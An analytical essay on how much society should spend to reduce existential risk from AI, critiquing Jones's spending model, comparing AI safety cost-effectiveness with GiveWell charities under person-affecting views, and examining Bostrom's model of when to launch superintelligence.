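The best share of national income to spend on safety research can fall as the research becomes more effective. The share is higher when spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk than when it would eliminate 20% or 80%. At 20%, less spending is worthwhile because each dollar removes less risk. At 80%, a smaller sum is enough to remove most of the removable risk.

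In the last row, Jones goes beyond self-interest by adding one future generation as large as the present population. Each of those lives counts for twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since a newborn has about twice as long to live. This triples the value at stake and nearly doubles the budget.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from the ranges above. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

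The 8.1% is an average of the budgets that would be best if the government knew which simulation run matched reality. No government will know that, so one choosing now would need a single budget that did well across all the possibilities. Finding that budget is a different calculation, and the 8.1% is not a recommendation. The simulations also treat every value within a range as equally likely. This is a convenient way to express ignorance, but it gives a world in which spending a year's GDP eliminates 95% of the removable risk the same weight as one in which it eliminates 5%.

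### When the right amount is nothing

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it gains. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay here means the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Jones starts with a 40-year-old whose remaining life is worth $10 million. Ten years later this person has 30 years left instead of 40, which lowers the value to $7.5 million. After discounting, that amount is worth about 120 years of consumption, which equals GDP in the model. Multiplying by the 1% risk, and by the half of it that money can remove, gives 0.6 years of GDP.

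With the central values, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. It falls to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective, or if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. With an initial risk of 0.1%, it is 0.3. In these three cases the product is below 1, so a self-interested society should spend nothing on safety.

### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

A willingness to pay of 0.6 years of GDP seems inconsistent with the main result. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. A society that would pay at most 0.6 years of GDP to remove all the removable risk should not pay 1.58 years of GDP to remove two-thirds of it.

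The contradiction comes from measuring income in two different units. When Jones sets the effectiveness of spending, an income of 1 means ten years of GDP. When he sets the value of life at 180, it means one year's consumption. The formula therefore includes the safety bought by ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. The number of years, *T*, appears in the condition for spending nothing because ten years of spending buys about ten times as much safety as one year. It also costs ten times as much, so *T* drops out once the cost is included.

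This leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 0.42 without Jones's approximation. Both are below 1, so the best budget under his central assumptions is zero. The last column of the table supports the same conclusion, because every budget costs at least $25 million per expected American death prevented and the model values most of those lives at $10 million or less.

With a ten-year period, correcting the mismatch has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's figure of 15.8% of national income is then right for a 10% risk of extinction within a decade, and his 8.3% for a 5% risk. With his other central values, the society should spend nothing on a risk below about 2.4%. A rough calculation over the ranges in his simulations suggests that the best amount to spend would then be zero in more than four-fifths of the runs, instead of a third.

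The 1.8% figure also shrinks when the spending is spread over ten years. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* rewrites the formula in dollars, giving 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person. That is about 1.8% of one year's consumption, paid once. Spread over ten years, it is $100 per person each year, or $34 billion for the country. That is still large compared with current safety spending, but it is only about 0.1% of GDP.

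Jones has kept his larger estimate. He gave the same simulation results in August 2025, and he still finds in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In an interview reported by Gilson (2026), he again put the average at slightly over 8%.

### What the model assumes about safety spending

The corrected result is no better evidence against spending than the original was for it, because both depend on ξ, which Jones sets at one half without giving a source. His July slides list the evidence on the effectiveness of spending among the open questions. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a talk to Stanford business alumni, he presents the calculation based on $10 million a life and calls it "incomplete" because it leaves out how effective the spending would be.

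Jones's central value implies that low-cost measures achieve little. Spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, or more than $100 trillion per point. Shulman and Thornley assume $400 billion for a tenth of a point, or $4 trillion per point. Jones's curve cannot represent a few very good early projects followed by steeply falling returns. If half the removable risk would remain after a full year's GDP had been spent, the curve implies that the first billion dollars would also achieve very little.

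If the first $400 billion instead reduces risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the best budget in Jones's model is a little over 1% of GDP a year. This keeps his other assumptions but counts all ten years of spending as a cost. The result is close to the minimum Jones recommends, though for a different reason: the first reductions in risk are cheap. At the effectiveness he assumes, the high value of life alone could not justify this budget. But Shulman and Thornley assumed the tenth of a point for a package aimed mainly at pandemics.

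The same is true of a smaller figure from Jones's recent talks, in which he says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the spending has to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to repay its cost. It would lower the risk by about 0.01 points at the effectiveness in his model, and by about 0.2 points at Shulman and Thornley's.

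The model also assumes that spending may fail to reduce risk but never increases it. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold) asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse.

The model also does not limit how fast a field can absorb money. The fall in risk depends only on the total spent, so spending $4.6 trillion in the first year reduces risk as much as spending the same sum gradually. Lashkari puts all AI investment in the United States at about 1% of GDP, so safety research would begin with a budget about sixteen times that size. The problem is clearest in the row for a five-year deadline, where the model raises the yearly share to 16.9% on the assumption that money can fully make up for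 the lost time.

Jones assumes that AI will arrive whatever the society does. Income in the model follows a fixed path, and the only decision is how much to spend on safety. But Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. A company that tests a system for six months before releasing it may spend very little on the tests, and the main loss is six months without the product. The model leaves out that loss, so it can't be used to compare a delay with a research programme that reduces the risk by the same amount. In his August slides, Jones himself asks whether effective measures might include slowing down or concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research.

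Lashkari also questions treating the decision as a single bet with known odds. A government can spend a moderate amount, see what it learns about the risk and the remedies, and then revise the budget. Early spending therefore has a value that the model omits, because it produces information. This is also a reason not to commit 16% of GDP for ten years at the start.

### The comparison with Covid-19

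Jones begins with the pandemic. He says Americans "spent" about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, on a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. In the March draft, he compared the 0.3% with the risk from AI over the next decade. In the published chapter, he extended the period to "the next decade or two", which makes the claim about risk easier to accept but compares one year's economic loss with a danger spread over a longer time.

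He says that the comparison has many limitations, that the pandemic was relatively short, and that there is "little sense" that 4% was the right amount to lose. He relies more on an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, in which they calculated that society should have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to escape Covid-19 altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44% of the population. The 0.6 years of GDP in the AI model is also for escaping the danger altogether.

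The 4% and the 0.3% also measure different things. About 1.3 million Americans, nearly 0.4% of the population, died despite the lost output. The benefit of the 4% loss was the deaths it prevented, and Jones doesn't estimate how many there were. Much of the loss came from people staying at home to avoid infection, not from a budget that anyone chose.

That private motive is missing for AI. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home mainly lowered their own risk, and that governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. If AI could kill everyone, spending by one country also protects all the others. Lashkari adds that Covid-19 deaths were easy to attribute and the costs of prevention were well defined, and that neither is true for AI. He suggests climate change as another comparison and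 puts American spending on preventing it at 0.6% to 1.2%.

Chevalier prefers to compare AI with asteroids, which can also cause extinction. She estimates, generously, that the United States spent $3 billion on learning to deflect them, including a successful test on a harmless asteroid in 2022. She roughly guesses that this spending halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million to the American population, counting both extinction and an impact on the United States alone. Over ten years the risk falls by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 lives in expectation at roughly $750,000 each. If further spending would have worked equally well, a country that valued each life at Jones's $7.5 million should have spent more.

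Low spending on the deflection programme doesn't by itself show that society places a low value on deflecting asteroids. The programme may have been cheap, with nothing comparable left to buy. But Chevalier's history of the programme supports her reading. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and then left the project largely unfunded at first. She allows that Jones may be right about what a society should spend if extinction is as bad as all the individual deaths added together. Her evidence concerns what societies do, and on asteroids they have spent far less than his method recommends.

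### A planner who would give up most of consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger numbers than Jones. They ask what a benevolent planner acting for humanity would pay to remove the risk of extinction from AI, and conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. Their formulas imply that the planner would permanently give up about 70% of consumption to escape a one-off 10% risk. This assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, that the economy grows at 5% a year after a safe transition to AI, and that the planner discounts at 3%. With growth at 30%, the share rises to almost 90%.

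The planner's calculation includes later generations, because it adds up well-being from the arrival of AI to the end of time, discounted at between 0.2% and 5% a year. If well-being stays constant, years more than forty years away get about 30% of the weight at a 3% discount rate and 92% at 0.2%. The result therefore needs some adjustment before it can count as a finding about people alive today.

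The adjustment is small because later generations in the model also help to pay. If the planner considered only the next forty years and stopped paying after that, the share would fall from 71% to 69%.

The share is so large because the planner places a high value on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would make the minimum roughly a dollar a year. With logarithmic well-being, a year of life is then worth about eleven years of consumption. The official American figures imply about four and a half, since $10 million spread over forty years is $250,000 a year. At that lower value, with growth still at 5%, the planner would give up about 46% of consumption to remove the 10% risk.

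Growiec and Prettner prefer to assume that people are more averse to risk, with a coefficient of 1.5. A year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, about a hundred times what people's choices about dangerous jobs suggest. The planner would give up more than 99.9% of consumption to remove a 10% risk. Jones assumes even stronger risk aversion, with a coefficient of 2, but avoids this result by adding a constant to well-being, set so that a life is worth $10 million.

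Even the 46% is a price for removing the whole risk with certainty. To turn it into a budget, Growiec and Prettner would need an estimate of how much of the risk each dollar removes, which Jones had to assume.

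## Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

A donor can save a life for far less than the US government is willing to spend to save one. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, estimates that saving one life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash payments to Nigerian families who have their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. The US Department of Transportation values one statistical life at $14.2 million. By GiveWell's estimates, that sum would save between 2,600 and 4,100 people, most of them young children.

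Shulman and Thornley's package passes the government's cost-benefit test, but a donor should probably decline to fund most of it. Cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life saved, about fifteen times as much as with malaria nets. If the package cut the risk by 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, saving a life would still cost $16,000, about three times as much as with nets.

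The AI part of the package might do better. If its $10 billion removed a tenth of the decade's AI risk, it would save about 5 million lives at $2,000 each. To match the cost per life saved of GiveWell's charities, it would have to remove about 4% of that risk, roughly twenty times the reduction needed to pass the government's test.

### Lewis's estimate

In 2018, Lewis estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing existential risk. He took a world population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so in an extinction each person would lose an average of 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, which is 0.01% a year. He then supposed that spending $1 billion in a given year would remove 1% of that year's risk, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million. That would save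 an expected 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each.

Lewis reports an expected 330,000 years of life saved, rather than 247,000, and an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000 per year of life. Both differences arise because he entered his inputs as ranges. The share of the risk removed, for example, could be anything from 0.5% to 2%. The high ends of the ranges raise the average benefit.

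The $9,200 figure is an average of the cost per year of life in different cases, so cases in which the money achieves little raise it a lot. Suppose a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 60,000 or 600,000 years of life. The cost per year is about $16,700 in the bad case and $1,700 in the good one, which averages about $9,200. But a donor who paid for two such projects, one that went badly and one that went well, would save 660,000 years for $2 billion, or about $3,000 per year. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible should therefore use the $3,000 figure from Lewis's model.

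Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is "still a good buy" on a person-affecting view, but probably not the best one. The lower figure strengthens the case that it is a good buy, since health services in rich countries pay ten times as much for a year of life. But it is probably still not the best, because if a child saved by one of GiveWell's charities lives another sixty years, each year costs between $60 and $90, and a year of life from Lewis's project costs more than thirty times as much.

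That gap could close if the risk is higher, or if spending reduces it more, than Lewis assumed. If the risk is one in six, as Ord estimates, instead of 1%, and each $1 billion removes 3% of the year's risk instead of 1%, Lewis's calculation gives a cost of about $80 per year of life. He accepted that people with such beliefs might find their best opportunities in reducing existential risk.

The ranking can change depending on whether the $1 billion is spent once or every year. Lewis meant every year, but a reader of the post took it as a single payment that lowers the risk for the whole century, and got $40 per year of life, which is cheaper than nets. Another commenter quoted his own estimate from the year before, which came to $125 per life. It assumed a 10% risk from AI within fifty years and a one-off $1 billion that removes 1% of that risk. Neither commenter gave evidence about how long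 the reduction in risk from $1 billion would last.

### Lifland's price list

Lifland wrote *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* in August 2022 because he suspected that Nanda, Alexander and others had skipped this comparison. He gave no value to future people and estimated, for several fields, the cost of saving a life or doing an equal amount of good for animals. The last column of the table shows how one change affects each figure.

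| Use of the money | Lifland's cost per life | How he reached it | After one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $375 | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $37.50 if the 1% is a full percentage point |
| Animal welfare | $450 | Ten times as effective as GiveWell's charities | 45 cents on one commenter's estimate for chickens |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | A published estimate, divided by about 100 | $104,167 without the division |
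| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of 5 billion deaths | $12,500 at the published cost of $250 billion |
| Bed nets | $4,500 | GiveWell | $5,500 on GiveWell's current figure |

On these figures, every other use of the money is four to twelve times as cost-effective as nets. But the biological figure starts from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that $250 billion removes 1% of the risk. With Ord's 3% risk and 8 billion people, that saves 2.4 million lives at $104,167 each. Because the 1% is a deliberately cautious guess, Lifland supposed that the true cost might be ten to a hundred times lower, and he used a hundred. He justified this partly by the smaller pandemics that the same work would prevent, a real benefit that he didn't estimate.

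Lewis took his assumption about effectiveness from the same paper. His $3,000 per year of life comes to about $100,000 per life, almost exactly the published figure that Lifland started from. Without the division by a hundred, Lifland's estimate of the cost of reducing biological risk would be about the same as Lewis's, although Lewis's covers extinction from any cause.

Lifland's nuclear row is inconsistent with his biological one. He says he assumes that nuclear risk is as easy to reduce as biological risk, but he uses $25 billion as the cost of a 1% reduction in nuclear risk. The published cost for biological risk is $250 billion, and the $1,000 per life in his biological row implies $2.4 billion. At the published cost, saving a life from nuclear war would cost $12,500, nearly three times what his table gives for saving one with bed nets. At the implied cost, it would be $120, a small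 fraction of the bed net figure.

The AI row is based on an estimate by 80,000 Hours, already several years old at the time, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland couldn't tell whether this meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point. He also didn't know how many years of spending it required, and guessed thirty years. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker who worked on AI, replied that the available grants would achieve substantially less.

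Lifland also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk in general, based on a proposed fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point cut in the risk. A commenter objected that this is what the fund would be willing to pay, and doesn't show that any project could achieve the cut for that amount. The fund's proposer added that some of his favorite projects would help survivors rebuild, which does little for the people a catastrophe kills.

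Lifland thought the estimates in his table were too rough to separate options within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other. He argued that anyone who ranks existential risk clearly ahead of the alternatives probably has to care about future people. The errors in the table support him, because they are large enough to put bed nets at the top of the ranking or near the bottom.

### Estimates since 2022

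Laura Duffy (2023) made a more careful comparison for Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, a series of studies on how to choose between causes. She compared twelve hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk with mosquito nets and with campaigns for farmed hens and shrimp. Each project cost $100 million and had some chance of having no effect and some chance of making things worse.

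In her model, nets save about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. Her three most cautious projects save between 13 and 88 years, and the best project she considers possible saves 844. A project does at least ten times as well as nets if it lowers the risk by more than 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion. At that rate, cutting the risk by a full percentage point would cost less than about $67 billion, whereas Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures imply a cost of $4 trillion.

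Duffy counts everyone who will live during the next 120 to 180 years, including many people who don't exist yet. Her results imply that about 1.2 trillion years of life are at stake, five times Lewis's 247 billion. If she counted only people alive today, her projects would do roughly a fifth as well. The three cautious ones would then do no better than nets, and even the best possible one would do less than ten times as well as nets.

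She also considered donors who dislike the risk that their money will do nothing or cause harm. Even if this dislike was slight, every project with a large chance of backfiring became worse than giving nothing. This matters for AI safety because many people in the field believe that some past safety work sped up dangerous AI. Nets rarely have this problem, since a donor can be nearly sure that a large enough distribution will save somebody.

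*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) reports two very different results. The low estimate counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive and assumes each has forty more years to live. If extinction comes in thirty years, preventing it saves ten years per person, or 83 billion years in all. The estimate also assumes that twenty years of work by 10,000 researchers has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. That comes to about 40 years of life, or one life, per year of one researcher's work. By the post's reckoning, someone who gives £3,000 a year to effective charities saves slightly more.

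The middle estimate is 25,000 times the low one. Unborn people account for less than a fifth of the years at stake, so they can't explain the difference. Most of it comes from assuming that the research has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by five percentage points, which makes its expected effect 250 times as large. The rest comes from assuming an earlier catastrophe and longer lives, and from dividing the effect among fewer researchers. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year to employ, a donor would pay $100,000 per life saved on the low estimate and $4 on the middle one.

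*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) estimated that one new researcher's work does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. Most of the 90 billion people it counts as at stake are not yet born, and counting only the living would cut the estimate to less than $500,000. In May its author acknowledged that one input, a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe, had no source. He had attributed it to forecasters whose estimate was 25%.

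The same post argues that powerful AI may soon make GiveWell's charities less valuable, and lowers its estimate of their value by about a quarter. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the scenario in which AI ends malaria and the child "would have been saved anyway". This reasoning is wrong for a net bought today, because a child who dies of malaria this year can't benefit from a cure in 2033. The risk that the child will die in an AI catastrophe is a better reason to value nets less, but a 10% risk lowers their value by at most a tenth.

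Firmer estimates of what AI safety spending achieves may not be available soon. In the discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), the grantmaker Claire Zabel pointed out that GiveWell uses studies that can take eight years, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Research methods gain and lose popularity within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its influence after an election. An estimate of what such a group achieves per dollar may be out of date before anyone has checked it.

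### What the next dollar buys

A donor adds to what others already give, so the relevant cost is the cost of saving one more life. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made this point in reply to Lifland. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, but he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the coming decades. An extra donation would then do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion.

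Todd suggested that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, and that the next point might cost $100 billion or more. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, each point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so the cost per life would rise from $125 to at least $1,250. The 80,000 Hours newsletter put the most a donor should pay at $234 billion per point, but if GiveWell's charities save a life for $4,500, the limit is $360 billion. Above that, those charities would save more lives for the same money.

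Global health spending also has diminishing returns. In 2025 GiveWell considered grants that did at least 8 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, while its average grant did about 16 times as much. The least effective grants it accepted therefore did about half as much good per dollar as the average. If the same holds for its top charities, saving one more life costs closer to $9,000 than $4,500.

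That cost may rise, because much more money is arriving. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had promised $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations. Seven months later, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off increase to that amount. GiveWell funds the most cost-effective opportunities first and warns that a rapid increase in funding could quickly reduce what each dollar achieves. But according to GiveWell, more than 4 million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes. Even at twice the present cost, saving a life with nets would be far cheaper than with Lewis's project.

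Todd thought a donor could put existential risk first without being a strong longtermist. He estimated that it would be enough to value all future generations together at 10 to 100 times the present one. If the future is long, each future person needs only a small weight to reach that total. With 800 billion people still to come, giving each of them a tenth of the weight of a living person makes them count for ten times as much as everyone alive.

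### Who counts, and at what age

Lewis's figure applies to money that lowers the risk in the year it is spent. On the strictest person-affecting view, the same reduction in risk is worth less the later it comes, because the people now alive age and die. A commenter found that delaying it by ten years raised the cost from about $9,000 to $12,000 per year of life, even without excluding the people who would have died by then. Lewis also thought the risk was probably lower in 2018 than it would be later, which makes the problem worse. A strict view therefore gives a donor good reason to work on dangers expected in the next few years, but very little reason to work on dangers expected in the 2090s.

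This view also has odd implications for planning. Someone who starts a four-year degree to fight malaria afterwards will mostly protect children who don't exist when the course starts. Under this view, those children don't count when the student enrols but count fully by graduation.

A broader view also counts people who will exist whatever the donor does. Lewis illustrates the difference with a bomb on a thousand-year timer. On the strict view, planting it harms nobody, but on the broader view it wrongs the people who will be alive when it explodes. The broader view gives full weight to everyone killed by a catastrophe in 2118, but none to the descendants they would have had.

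It is hard to find future people who will exist whatever we do. A child conceived a moment later would be a different child, and any large project slightly changes when people meet and conceive. Within a few generations, a programme to prevent extinction would probably have changed the identity of everyone born. Two commenters argued that the broader view therefore reduces to the strict one, unless its supporters care about the size of the future population rather than particular people. Lewis thought most people drawn to person-affecting views would rather try to solve this problem than accept that a long enough delay makes the bomb harmless.

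The choice of view makes little difference to the case for nets, which protect children within a year or two of the donation. But applying the strict view to animals as well nearly eliminates the case for helping farm animals. Chickens live between forty days and two years, and a farm that gives up cages usually starts with its next flock, so hardly any of the hens that benefit are alive when the donor gives. A donor who takes this view should therefore ignore the $450 row in Lifland's table.

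A two-year-old who dies of malaria loses sixty years of life, nearly twice Lewis's figure of 32.5 for an average adult killed in a catastrophe. If donors count years lost instead of treating the two deaths as equally bad, the price at which they should switch to nets falls from $360 billion per percentage point of risk reduction to about $195 billion.

Some philosophers deny that the youngest lose the most by dying. On Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account, death is bad for someone to the extent that they are psychologically connected to the future they lose. A two-year-old has few such connections, so saving a twenty-year-old is more important. The account greatly weakens the case for charities that mainly save young children. It weakens the case for preventing extinction less, because most of the people an extinction would kill are adults, though even adults are only partly connected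 to who they will be in forty years. A donor who accepts the account may have more reason to prefer reducing existential risk to buying bed nets, and even more reason to prefer charities that improve lives to either.

Many supporters of person-affecting views also accept an asymmetry in which creating a miserable person is a harm but creating a happy one is not a gain. On this view, preventing extinction saves people alive today but also allows all future miserable lives, which future happy lives can't offset. Two commenters on Lewis's post thought this could make preventing extinction bad overall. A donor can avoid that conclusion by counting only people who already exist, but must then accept that creating someone who will suffer terribly is not a harm.

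### Whether people choose causes this way

Alexander replied to Lifland that he doubted such comparisons were relevant to any decision. Someone choosing between keeping their family alive and giving chickens bigger cages, he wrote, won't decide by counting QALYs. He added that effective altruists spent more on global health than on AI risk and animal welfare combined, so they weren't deciding by such comparisons either. He also argued that a perfect philosopher would have to settle a dozen awkward questions before reaching longtermism, such as whether the end of humanity would be good for farm animals.

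Alexander is right about what moves people, but a donation is a poor way to protect one's family. Suppose that $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which is a fairly optimistic assumption. At that rate, a gift of $5,000 lowers each person's risk by one in 2 billion, which is worth less than a cent per person at the government's value of $14.2 million per life. Nearly all of the benefit goes to strangers. A donor who gives for their sake has reason to ask whether bed nets would help strangers more.

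Lifland replied that he was concerned about being honest with people deciding on a career. He was happy to open with the danger and leave the philosophy for later. But he thought that if recruiters know their case for AI safety over malaria depends partly on future generations, they should say so before anyone changes jobs.

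## When the interests of living people favour taking the risk

The calculations so far include only the harm that the source of a catastrophe could do. That is fair for an asteroid, but a technology that might kill everyone may also save many people from dying of age and disease. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, people it could have saved would die during a delay, and someone who counts only existing people has to weigh those deaths against the risk of extinction.

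The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, attempts this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which other writers have compared it. The patient may die during surgery, but without it they will die of the disease.

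### A longer life against a sudden death

The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises expected lifespan when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

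The general formula uses the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (m₀) and after a successful launch (m₁), and the quality of a year of life before (q₀) and after (q₁). Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off for an acceptable risk of death would be 33%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the cut-off would be 67%.

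The 97% cut-off involves no discounting, so a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year. Discounting future years at a rate ρ adds ρ to both death rates, so if quality of life is equal in both cases, the cut-off becomes 1 − (m₁ + ρ) ÷ (m₀ + ρ). At a discount rate of 3% a year, it falls from 97% to 44%.

It also assumes that everyone gets the extra years. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires did. Suppose the treatments reached a tenth of the population and everyone else still had 40 years left. The average would be 176 years, and the cut-off without discounting would still be 77%. But the average doesn't show that nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

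### How long to wait

Developers can also postpone a launch while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, and everyone has a 2.5% (1 in 40) chance of dying each year until the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the year's fall in risk is larger than the chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. The product is 2.5% × 80%, which is also 2 points. The best delay in this case is eight months.

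| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

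The published table has 14.3 years instead of 31, a misprint that a commenter found. Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and the work is soon done when it is fast.

The launch date affects expected lifespan less than the table suggests. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching at once gives people an expected 1,120 years of life. The best delay, eight months, adds less than a year, and a five-year delay takes away only about 2%. One commenter calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for future generations would wait 11 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6%, compared with 19% after eight months.

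The model also overstates how many people would die during a delay. It assumes that 2.5% of the world's population dies each year, which would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the figure Bostrom cites. That rate comes from treating 40 years of remaining life as a constant yearly risk of death, when most people face a very low risk for decades and a high one in old age. The actual death rate is about 0.8% a year and will rise slowly as the people now alive grow older. With that rate in the model, the eight-month delay becomes nearly eleven years. At an initial risk of 5%, launching at once would still be best.

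### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements cumulatively. The table shows the best delay when research removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
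| Life after launch also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year of life also worth less than the one before | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the delay because distant centuries count for less, so surviving the next few decades matters relatively more. A better life after the launch shortens the delay and can reverse the effect of discounting. At an initial risk of 50%, for example, a higher discount rate lengthens the delay if life stays as good as it is now, but shortens it if life becomes twice as good, because people who discount more want the better life sooner.

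The last refinement accounts for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining years if losing meant dying immediately. Even so, the cautious person in the model launches when the risk is about 20% if research removes 10% of the risk a year. If research removes half the risk a year, they wait until it is about 4%.

### Fast to the capability, then a pause

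Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use its abilities in their own work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and then 2%. These rates, which are guesses, imply that the first sixteen months remove nearly half of the risk and the following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. If AGI were available today with a risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause before launch would be about sixteen months. At 80%, it would be just over six years. These results depend less on the death rate than the basic model's do, because most of the safety gains come early.

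His advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and safety work done before it arrives removes 5% of the risk each year. If developers could somehow have AGI at once, the best plan would be to get it, pause for sixteen months, and launch it 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

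The plan depends on developers stopping when they reach AGI, and on how much safety work on weaker systems can achieve. If that work achieves more than the model assumes, there is less reason to hurry through the early years. Bostrom recognises the problem of getting developers to stop when he adds safety tests to the model. The tests allow an early launch if the system passes and a longer wait if it fails, but they are useful only if the people in charge act on the results.

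Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, move development into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. He thinks the least risky kind is a leading developer using up some of its lead over competitors, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. Government moratoriums and international bans can last longer, but they are more likely to last too long.

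A short voluntary pause by one developer would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk of extinction only very slightly. If the pause postponed AI's medical benefits by three days, and those benefits would have prevented every death in that time, it would cause about 510,000 deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points would make up for them.

### Different dates for different people

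The best date to launch superintelligence varies greatly from person to person. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so they give up very little safety by waiting a decade. But if research removes a tenth of the risk of launching each year, then under the basic model, someone with a 5% annual chance of dying should favour launching at any risk below about 32%.

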